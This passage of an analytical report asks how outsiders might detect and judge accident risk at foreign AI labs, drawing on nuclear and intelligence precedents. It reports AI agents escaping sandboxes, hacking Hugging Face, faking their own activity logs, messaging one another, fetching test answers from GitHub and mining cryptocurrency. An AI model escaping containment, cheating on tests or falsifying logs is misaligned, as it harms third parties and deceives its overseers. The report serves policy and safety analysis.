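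Still, this is better evidence of care than a signed pledge, because Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability and published the figures. DeepSeek's rival model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, so Moonshot also let a competitor stay ahead on this test. A low score alone would have been much weaker evidence. Kimi K3 was also weak at hacking, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may have been a side effect of distillation from a stronger model.

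Outsiders can test the released weights but not a version with the data left in, so they must rely on Moonshot's account of how much removing it achieved. Moonshot may also have had other motives, since China had proposed export controls on AI that generates malware or finds software flaws the week before the announcement. Removing the data probably took longer than a week, but the company might have known about the proposal in advance.

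### From the model back to the lab

A model's behaviour is often weak evidence of its lab's safety practice. An open-weight developer may put little effort into refusals because it knows users can remove them, or because it believes people should be free to ask what they like. Neither reason affects whether its engineers isolate a model during training or watch the alerts. DeepSeek's 94 percent is therefore serious evidence about misuse but very weak evidence about containment. Conversely, OpenAI's GPT models are among the best at refusing, but that did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

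Refusals of harmful requests and safety against loss of control can also change at different rates. In May 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that, in the organization's latest monitoring results, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An analyst who used refusal scores to measure accident risk would have reported progress that the loss-of-control results did not show.

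Some test results are more closely related to accidents. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email can do damage that neither its developer nor its user wanted, so GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that Z.ai's staff have worked on a relevant problem. A habit of cheating in tests is also informative, because it may come from how the lab trained the model. In August, Kimi K3 left a sandbox to fetch the answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3"越狱",跑到GitHub"抄答案"!是失控还是测试有漏洞?* (2026), the firm that ran the test questioned Moonshot's internal safeguards, while the British institute blamed the firm's test setup. Both could be right, since the firm left a gap in its setup and the model used it. But OpenAI's models had cheated in much the same way, so the habit doesn't set Moonshot apart from its American rivals.

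The most serious limit is that testers see only what a lab releases. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes asking whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. An assessor would need to know how capable those agents are, what they can access inside the company and who monitors them. None of this comes with the weights. Moonshot's cuts made the public model less dangerous, but the version that solved 90.5 percent of the tasks had already been running on Moonshot's own computers, where the cuts would have made no difference if a sandbox had failed.

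If a released model behaves safely in tests, that is reassuring about the copies in public hands but is weak evidence about any stronger model still inside the lab, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in August. Labs have good reasons to hold such models back, including safety, but the more they hold back, the less a foreign government can learn about the hazard from public releases. If Chinese labs also stopped publishing the weights of their best models, American testers would be in the same position as those in Beijing, sending questions to a hosted model whose filters they can't switch off.

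## Noticing that an accident has happened at a foreign lab

Tests of released models can't reveal an accident with a model that hasn't been released, but the logs of websites and companies that an escaped agent reaches might. The lab's government doesn't control most of those logs, just as Moscow didn't control the air monitors in Sweden that detected radiation from Chernobyl. Logs are worse evidence than radiation of where an accident started, though, because an agent can send its traffic through servers in several countries, and the traffic may not identify the model or its operator.

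OpenAI's accidents in 2026 are a good test of what outsiders can notice, because the company later published many of the dates when its own staff noticed things.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In late May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw the company's agents reach the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July, after an internal service failed, the company opened a security investigation, but the managers in charge did not realise that agents had been passing messages to one another. Testing resumed, and within days agents were inside Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it connected them to the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

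OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by practice and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause had begun in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). When OpenAI made the announcement, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

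On 20 September, a model that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot during a test. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it had again paused training of its most advanced models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reported that training resumed on 1 October.

Meanwhile, researchers at Transluce, an American nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, had found older activity in the records of a public web-security service. Their paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents had been using the service to get round restrictions since at least 6 March.

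| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | From whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a public service to get round restrictions | From 6 March or earlier | 23 September | Cable and colleagues | Over six months |
| OpenAI staff see unauthorised internet access | Late May | 26 August | OpenAI | Three months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | One week from the start |
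| OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI | One day |
| First training pause | Two weeks from late July | 18 August | OpenAI | About three weeks |
| Second escape and pause | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI | Five days |

Early accounts also understated the scale. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described two agents. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 had taken part and about 1,200 had exchanged messages. A foreign government relying on the first week's news would have seriously underestimated the accident.

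### Signals an outsider could watch for

The delays below are rough estimates, based on the OpenAI case where it offers any evidence.

| Signal | Likely delay | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual traffic traced to a lab | Days to many months | A customer's agent, a criminal, ordinary data collection |
| Report from an affected company | Days to months | A deliberate attack by someone else |
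| Service withdrawn or release delayed | Weeks | Bugs, a shortage of chips, fear of misuse, new rules |
| Fall in power draw | Hours, for someone with a meter | Maintenance, a finished training run, work moved elsewhere |
| Emergency meetings | Hours to days, for someone with a source inside | An ordinary cyberattack, a business crisis |
| Staff leaks | Weeks to months | Exaggeration, grievances, misbehaviour that testers provoked |
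| Legal filings | Days to weeks, if the public ever sees them | Precautionary reports of minor events |

### Traces and victims

A foreign government could have found the agents' traces without help. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a private security team spent 48 hours on the case, using only public data, and found that agents had probed sites belonging to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Mayo Clinic and others. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agents targeted 55 organisations' sites between March and 20 September, and that most of the data they collected was public. Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible.

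But these investigators knew what to look for. OpenAI had already admitted to the July break-in, and Transluce tied some of the older activity to the company by linking it to groups of agents that others had traced to OpenAI. In April, an analyst looking at the same records would have seen odd, persistent requests for public information and might have blamed a clumsy data-collection business. Attribution is still often impossible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of such cases, includes several whose model and operator nobody has identified.

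Identifying the model doesn't always identify the lab. Anyone can run an agent on a Chinese open-weight model, so traffic from such an agent could come from a student in Brazil. An unreleased model would point much more clearly to its developer, but outsiders have no copy to compare the traffic with.

Hugging Face, a victim of the intrusion, published its notice three days after the intrusion ended and three days before OpenAI's own alarm. It had reason to hurry because its users needed to replace their access keys. But the notice left open whether the attacker was using a commercial model with broken safeguards or an open-weight one, so a reader in Beijing on 16 July would have known about an attack but had no particular reason to suspect an accident at a lab. The US government was somewhat better placed because, as The Decoder noted, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised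 its models were responsible.

Analysts can also check a lab's own account against a victim's report. When OpenAI took responsibility, its description of how the agents got in differed materially from Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Other victims took longer to come forward. Agents targeted an Australian government health-data agency on 20 and 21 June, but Australia did not disclose until late September that an OpenAI agent had obtained non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*).

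Outsiders may even have been slightly ahead of OpenAI in September. On 24 September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described signs that the company's agents had still been active in recent weeks, including a possible attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had until then reported no such activity after 20 July, and it disclosed its second escape on 25 September. It would therefore have been wrong to take two months without a reported incident as proof that the August repairs had worked.

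### Changes at the lab itself

OpenAI said that the July accident did not affect its products, so customers abroad would not have noticed an interruption. But on 7 August, eleven days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was holding back its next model, citing the model's skill at hacking. An analyst would have learned from this that the hazard was growing, but not that training had stopped or that an accident was part of the reason.

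A fall in power draw would be the quickest signal of a pause, but also one of the hardest to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab stops work on a quarter of the chips at a 300 MW site, and that an idle chip uses a third of its normal power. The site's draw falls by 50 MW, or a sixth. If the lab gives half of those chips other work, it falls by only 25 MW. Satellite images of cooling fans show whether a building is running, but would probably miss a change that small. Someone with access to the grid operator's records might see it, but would then have to distinguish it from the end of an ordinary training run. OpenAI's August pause would have been particularly hard to spot because it covered only some reinforcement learning and the company kept serving its customers.

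A government could learn from a lab's emergency meetings only if it had a source inside the lab or access to its messages, and even then the people in the room might not know what had happened. A call between OpenAI's security managers intercepted on 5 July would probably have been about a broken internal service. A spy on the team that saw the unauthorised internet access in May could have reported it weeks before the company's leaders understood it, but only if the spy recognised its importance. Public appearances are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council in the same week as the second escape, and nobody could have inferred the escape from that.

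Leaks can suggest how common a problem is, though they are imprecise. On 26 September unnamed sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. The count includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, even if none caused an accident. The leak is good evidence that misbehaviour is widespread inside American labs, but weak evidence about how often it has effects outside them.

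Leaks also depend on how safe employees feel speaking out. California's AI law protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced who is covered. Contractors lost all protection, although they may see much of what goes wrong.

### What the law would have forced OpenAI to report

According to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no general US law requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour it finds in testing. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. A model that escapes its sandbox without harming anyone may trigger neither duty.

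*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, the first state law written for such cases, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The law applies to accidents during internal use, and developers must state in their reports whether an incident involved such use. The gap is in the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a similar condition applies to the theft of a model's weights, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly confirms that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

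One category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the company arguably should have reported the accident after all. But the law sets a high threshold for catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths, and a company could reasonably claim that stealing test answers came nowhere near it. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were following the law.

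A filing would have been of little use to Beijing anyway. Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents to California's emergency office, according to Brookings, and *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. New York's law defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois has since become the third state to require incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

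The accidents have increased support for stricter rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, believes that his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in if the governor had not vetoed it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it caused no harm. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking precautions. IFP also wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

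The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both the United States and China, despite China's 2025 emergency guidelines. This limits what the two governments could tell each other through the channel they agreed to in September.

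### Accidents involving Chinese models

The clearest account of an accident at a Chinese lab came from its own researchers. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team linked to Alibaba about an agent called ROME, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first took it for an ordinary security problem, then found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. The disclosure was a small part of a long paper on how to train agents, so an analyst who read only the titles and abstracts of Chinese research would have missed it.

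Other evidence concerns Chinese models rather than Chinese labs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 left its sandbox while outsiders were testing it. In October, a volunteer writing for Transluce reported that models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and the American company xAI had tried to get past bot checks on a US government website. The attempts happened during public benchmarks, which anyone can run, and the volunteer did not establish that any had succeeded. This evidence shows that Chinese models behave in some of the same ways as American ones, but not that a Chinese lab has lost control of one.

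### What would stay inside the building

Outsiders have the best chance of noticing an agent that attacks another company, because the victim has its own logs and a reason to publish. An agent that collects public data also leaves traces, though people may not recognise them for months. If a model's weights escaped, outsiders might find out when someone ran the copy, but a copy that did nothing conspicuous could go unnoticed indefinitely.

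An accident confined to the lab's network might leave no outside trace. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, and the public knows this only because OpenAI published it. A model that sabotages an experiment, lies to its testers or corrupts the training of its successor might also leave no outside trace. These failures may be more serious than the theft of test answers, since their effects could carry over into later models.

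The known accidents are also probably the clumsier ones. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, and that much activity is easy to reconstruct. A more capable agent might need far fewer actions, or delete the evidence as it went.

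## Combining the indicators into a judgement

Much of what happens inside a foreign lab leaves no trace outside it, so analysts must judge its accident risk from indirect evidence that varies widely in quality. The table below grades the main kinds of evidence about nuclear plants, biological laboratories and AI labs. The grades are rough, and a particular case may deserve a higher or lower one.

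| Indicator | Evidence of hazard | Evidence of safety practice | How hard to fake | Goes stale after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: reactor design | Strong | Weak | Very hard | Decades |
| Nuclear: reports from visiting engineers | Some | Strong | Hard during a long stay | A few years |
| Nuclear: radioactivity measured abroad | Strong, for what escaped | Shows a failure, seldom its cause | Almost impossible | Years |
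| Biological: a building's containment level | Some | Weak | Hard | Years |
| Biological: visitors' talks with staff | Weak | Moderate | Fairly easy | A year or two |
| Biological: map of human and animal cases | Some | Shows a failure, seldom its cause | Hard, though officials can seize records | Years |
| AI: power draw and chips | Strong, as an upper limit | Almost none | Hard at a large site | Months |
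| AI: policies and pledges | Weak | Weak | Easy | Months |
| AI: tests of released models | Strong, for those models | Weak to moderate | Hard with open weights | The next release |
| AI: traces of escaped agents | Some | Shows a failure, seldom its cause | Fairly easy to disguise | Weeks or months |

In all three fields, the evidence that is hardest to fake is mostly about hazard or past accidents. Evidence about daily practice depends more on what staff are willing to show a visitor, and AI labs have had no foreign visitors comparable to the engineers who worked at Soviet-designed reactors in the 1990s.

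### Why findings about AI labs expire

An assessment of an AI lab goes out of date faster than one of a reactor, because a lab can change its methods within weeks, while a reactor's basic design lasts for decades. American agencies told Congress in 2002 that the RBMK lacked containment, and this was still true in 2011. On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI described steps to strengthen its security and monitoring, so even an accurate account of its precautions from July was partly out of date. But another model got out in September, so announced repairs aren't proof of safety.

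The hazard also changes faster at an AI lab than at a power reactor. A reactor holds about the same amount of radioactive material from year to year, while a lab's next model may be able to do things its last one couldn't.

Nuclear accidents leave physical traces. Oak Ridge's scientists could work out the age of the waste at Mayak from its isotopes because cerium-144 decays at the same rate everywhere. AI models contain nothing that decays at a fixed rate. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, but that algorithms are much harder to count, and that discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still.

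### A worked example with likelihood ratios

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an imaginary Chinese lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release. The lab has published no safety framework, and foreign testers found its latest model easy to misuse, but it has signed its industry's safety commitment.

The analyst starts at even odds, which means odds of 1, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each observation in turn.

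| Observation | Probability if the lab tests | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it tests, so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| No published framework | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Weak resistance to misuse | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 19% |
| Signed commitment | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 22% |

The final odds are about 0.29. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 22 percent (0.29 ÷ 1.29). The commitment barely changes the estimate because labs sign it at nearly the same rate whether or not they test.

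Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the observations are independent once we know whether the lab tests its models, and they may not be. A developer that believes users will strip out any safeguards might see no point in training its model to refuse or in publishing a framework, so the analyst would be counting one attitude twice.

To correct for this, the analyst needs to estimate how common weak resistance is among labs that have no framework. If it is 50 percent for those that test and 75 percent for those that don't, the ratio for weak resistance rises from 0.43 to 0.67, and the final answer from 22 to 31 percent. If every lab with weak resistance also lacks a framework, the missing framework adds nothing to the test result, and the answer is 34 percent.

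The example's assumption that half of the labs that test also publish a framework deserves at least as much scrutiny. That share is probably too high for China, where no leading company had published a framework by mid-2026 and DeepSeek has reportedly run tests without releasing the results. If 85 percent of the labs that test publish no framework, its absence is almost worthless as evidence, and the answer is 33 percent even if the observations are independent.

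The starting odds matter most. After reading the same evidence, an analyst who began with a 25 percent probability that the lab runs tests would finish at 9 percent, while one who began at 75 percent would finish at 46 percent.

Whatever the answer, it isn't yet an estimate of accident risk. The analyst would have to judge containment separately, usually on worse evidence.

### Is an accident more likely in China?

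Starting odds should come from a base rate, meaning how often an event happens in similar places. Deciding which places are similar is difficult. An analyst could compare a Chinese AI lab with frontier labs everywhere, or with other hazardous industries in China.

The best-known argument for the second comparison is Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS, the Washington think tank. They begin with Chernobyl, a disaster that few people expected because they were watching the arms race, and argue that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. Drexel and Kelley give several reasons:

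- The Chinese public is unusually optimistic. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.
- The state suppresses news of disasters, so neither the public nor industry learns from them. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage.
- A country trying to overtake a rival accepts more risk than the one in the lead.
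- Officials hide bad news from their superiors, which turns accidents into catastrophes. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and weeks passed in Wuhan before it acknowledged that COVID-19 spread between people.

They also acknowledge that China regulates AI more than many countries do, but think the rules mostly protect the party. They grant that China was behind in the most advanced systems, but say its companies could copy foreign models and strip out the safety features. They accept that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads the field. A year later Drexel and a co-author repeated the main claim in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which refers to the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China.

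Optimism and haste would make a failure more likely, while censorship and frightened officials would make it harder to contain. The historical evidence is much stronger for the effect on containment. In the SARS and COVID-19 outbreaks, officials held back bad news while the harm spread. It is less clear how far this applies to AI, because an escaped agent could reach foreign servers within hours and the lab's own engineers would be the first people able to stop it. Their willingness to call for help would still matter, and China's record on that is discouraging.

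The evidence on Chinese attitudes to AI safety has changed since 2023. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley wondered whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", and Drexel said the Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral. By August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment had found a significant shift in how China's AI community viewed and discussed AI safety. A framework issued the following month under China's internet regulator included the possibility that AI might in future copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo session that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, as Zhang and colleagues report.

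Some of the later evidence is closer to engineering. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high-risk. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents can be "untrustworthy".

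In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026), also of CNAS, calls Chinese AI governance an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". This description fits much of it. The 2025 edition of the safety framework, for example, lists challenges to the existing social order among its risks. But a rule about blocking a misbehaving agent has an obvious engineering use, whatever the regulator's other aims.

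Drexel and Kelley also underestimated how much Chinese engineers could learn from accidents elsewhere. Chinese censors have little reason to hide an American failure. Nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Sina carried an article that opened with the accident and described a Tsinghua University team's method for predicting loss of control. This doesn't show that the Chinese government would be frank about an accident at a Chinese lab.

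### Turning the argument into a base rate

Drexel and Kelley's examples of disasters run from the famine of 1959–61 to a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996. These examples don't give a base rate, because Drexel and Kelley don't count the Chinese plants and laboratories that ran safely or compare accident rates in the same industries in both countries. For AI labs, the analyst would want the number of accidents per lab per year and an estimate of how many accidents stay secret.

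In 2026, models escaped from internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the five American companies in the AI Safety Index, so at least 40 percent of that group had an escape that year. If four leading Chinese labs each had a 40 percent chance of an escape in a year, and every escape became public, the chance of hearing about none would be 13 percent. If only one in four escapes became public, it would be 66 percent. A year with reported escapes in America and none in China is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs are safer.

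The two groups also differ in exposure. American labs had the most capable models, so their agents were better able to break out. Chinese labs are catching up, and Thorbecke notes that Chinese companies have invested heavily in agents and cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Most of those models are far behind the frontier, but each developer with a capable agent adds another sandbox that can fail.

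The rate also depends on what counts as an accident. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, says the agent cheated at the task it was given rather than going rogue. The break-in would therefore be excluded if only rebellion counted as an accident. We include it here because OpenAI didn't mean to attack anyone.

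On this evidence, a sensible analyst would start with the same failure rate for comparable labs in both countries, then assume that foreign governments would learn of a Chinese accident later than an American one. The case for this delay is much stronger than the case for an "outsized" likelihood of an accident. Drexel and Kelley proposed that the United States monitor advanced labs around the world for safety problems and plan for failures that cross borders. That would be worth doing even if the risk were the same everywhere.

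*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley, among others, in arguing that talk of an arms race with China serves to justify abandoning established safety standards in America. The warning about how people use such arguments is fair, but it doesn't fit Drexel and Kelley's article very well, since they urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work.

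### Errors of judgement

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The president appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the agencies were wrong, and its *Case Study* is a useful guide to the mistakes an analyst of foreign AI labs could make.

The agencies had reasons for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had estimated. According to the commission, it was reasonable to suppose that Iraq was still hiding something, but over time analysts began to presume it and to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They read contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment.

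Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, for instance, and most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. According to Time's summary, the CIA later explained that it had believed Saddam Hussein was still lying about these weapons because he used to lie about them.

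Likelihood ratios help analysts avoid reading secrecy as guilt. If an observation lowers the chance that a lab tests its models, the opposite observation must raise it. In the worked example, a lab without a framework has a 36 percent chance of testing, and a lab with one would have an 83 percent chance. Seventy percent of labs would have no framework, so the weighted average is 50 percent, which was the analyst's starting estimate. An analyst who finds silence and disclosure equally suspicious is no longer using the evidence. Beijing could also make this mistake by treating the pages that Anthropic blacked out of METR's study as proof of something terrible.

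Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that a rival thinks and works as they do. *CIA Declassifies ‘Oops’ Review on Iraq WMDs* (2012) quotes the CIA's admission that its analysts had failed to see the issue "through an Iraqi prism". An American analyst used to published frameworks may take the lack of one for carelessness. A Chinese analyst used to close ties between companies and the state may assume that Washington ordered an attack by an American lab's agent. Differences in vocabulary can also mislead analysts. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A keyword search for the English phrase would miss work that uses those terms.

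Repeated reports from one source can look like independent confirmation. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that a steady stream of reports on one subject gave the president an impression of mounting evidence even when they all came from the same source. Reports of AI model tests could mislead in a similar, though far less serious, way. Remler's 2026 report says that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is CAISI's finding from September 2025, so an analyst who has read both documents has only one measurement, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested.

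Threat analysts' priorities can leave gaps that nobody notices. Remler sorts the risks of Chinese AI into three domains: military and cyber power, censorship and espionage, and economic dominance. An accident inside a Chinese lab does not clearly fit any of them. Remler recommends faster assessments of released models and a classified programme to attack them in tests. These measures would improve estimates of the hazard, but they would not reveal whether anyone at DeepSeek can halt a training run at night. Remler is right, though, that Western safety researchers have concentrated on American developers and left a gap in what outsiders know about Chinese ones.

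Missing evidence is easy to overlook. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists the failure to recognise missing information among the well-documented weaknesses of human judgement. Analysts can guard against it by listing, before they look at any evidence, what they would expect to see from a careful lab, and then marking the items they had no means of seeing.

Memorable cases also distort estimates, because people tend to judge how probable an event is by how easily they can remember or imagine one like it. Chernobyl and Wuhan come to mind much faster than the many facilities where nothing happened. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of a book that a CIA officer wrote for his colleagues (*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer, 1999), describes this tendency. It also describes anchoring, the habit of starting from a convenient figure and adjusting it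 too little. An analyst who first read that DeepSeek's model answered 94 percent of malicious requests would probably remain too pessimistic about the company after seeing better results.

### Likelihood, confidence and a sample finding

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, amended 2022) gives American intelligence agencies a set of terms for expressing likelihood and assigns each term a range of probabilities.

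| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the worked example, 22 and 34 percent both count as "unlikely", so the analyst can use that word without settling exactly how far the missing framework and the weak resistance overlap. The starting odds are a bigger problem, because different choices give results of 9 and 46 percent, which belong in different categories.

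A confidence level (low, moderate or high) describes the evidence and reasoning rather than the event, as in the agencies' judgements about the origin of COVID-19. A well-made coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we can have high confidence in that figure. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign lab may also put the chance of an accident there at 50 percent, but should have low confidence in that estimate, because one good source could change it a lot. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

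According to a National Intelligence University paper from about 2019, the official standards never defined the confidence levels. Agencies agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also shows that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. For example, it would be nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow but express low confidence in that judgement, because near-certainty requires good evidence.

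The simplest remedy is to give the reason for the confidence level and say what would change the estimate, so that readers know when to revisit it. ODNI's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2011) does the second well in a passage on nuclear weapons. It judges an unauthorised launch highly unlikely as long as the existing safeguards remain in place and Russia enforces them, then adds that the agencies would be more concerned if central political authority broke down.

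A finding about the imaginary lab might read:

> The lab is unlikely to have tested its latest model for dangerous capabilities before release (about a 20 to 35 percent chance, if we start from even odds). We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have no source inside the lab and a different starting assumption would change the result considerably. The lab may test its models without publishing the results, as another Chinese developer reportedly has. We would raise our estimate if the lab published test results that outsiders could repeat, or delayed a release because of its own tests.

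The analyst should date the finding, name the model it covers, and review it when the lab releases another. A second finding, on containment, should accompany it. For most foreign labs, the analyst would have to begin that one by admitting that they don't know who monitors the test environments.

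## Using the findings: warning, help and the danger of looking like targeting

An analyst who assesses the accident risk of a rival's AI labs ends up with a file that would be useful to a saboteur. It records where the data centres are, which substation feeds each one, how the buildings are cooled, and whether anyone watches the alerts at night. Night staffing matters a great deal for judging containment, but knowing it would also help an attacker decide when to strike. If the lab's government learns that a foreign service is collecting these details, it will probably assume the service is choosing targets.

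Analysts can make accident assessments less useful for targeting by leaving out details they don't need. For example, they need to know whether a lab has engineers on duty overnight and how much power a site has in total, but not the engineers' names or which transformer would be hardest to replace. A government loses little by keeping such details out of its accident files, and can then share the files more freely. However, its rival can't check what was left out, and another agency in the same government may well be collecting the omitted details.

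### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

Beijing can point to a published American proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, released in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage any AI project that came close to giving a rival lasting dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might start with spying, then secretly hack a training run to degrade it. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling and, in the extreme, bomb the building. To keep such attacks from growing into a wider war, they wanted governments to spell out these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

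In their account, one reason a state might attack a rival's AI project is fear of an accident, since every country could suffer if the rival lost control of a very capable system. An assessment that a foreign lab was careless could then become an argument for a strike.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied that the nuclear comparison was misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on attacking a project still under way, and they doubted this would work reliably. Jason Ross Arnold objected that governments can't see a rival's progress well enough, because chips and buildings are poor measures of it and a breakthrough could come too fast to detect. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, thought the threat needed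 a clearer and much earlier trigger. Hendrycks and a co-author answered that some ambiguity has always been unavoidable in deterrence.

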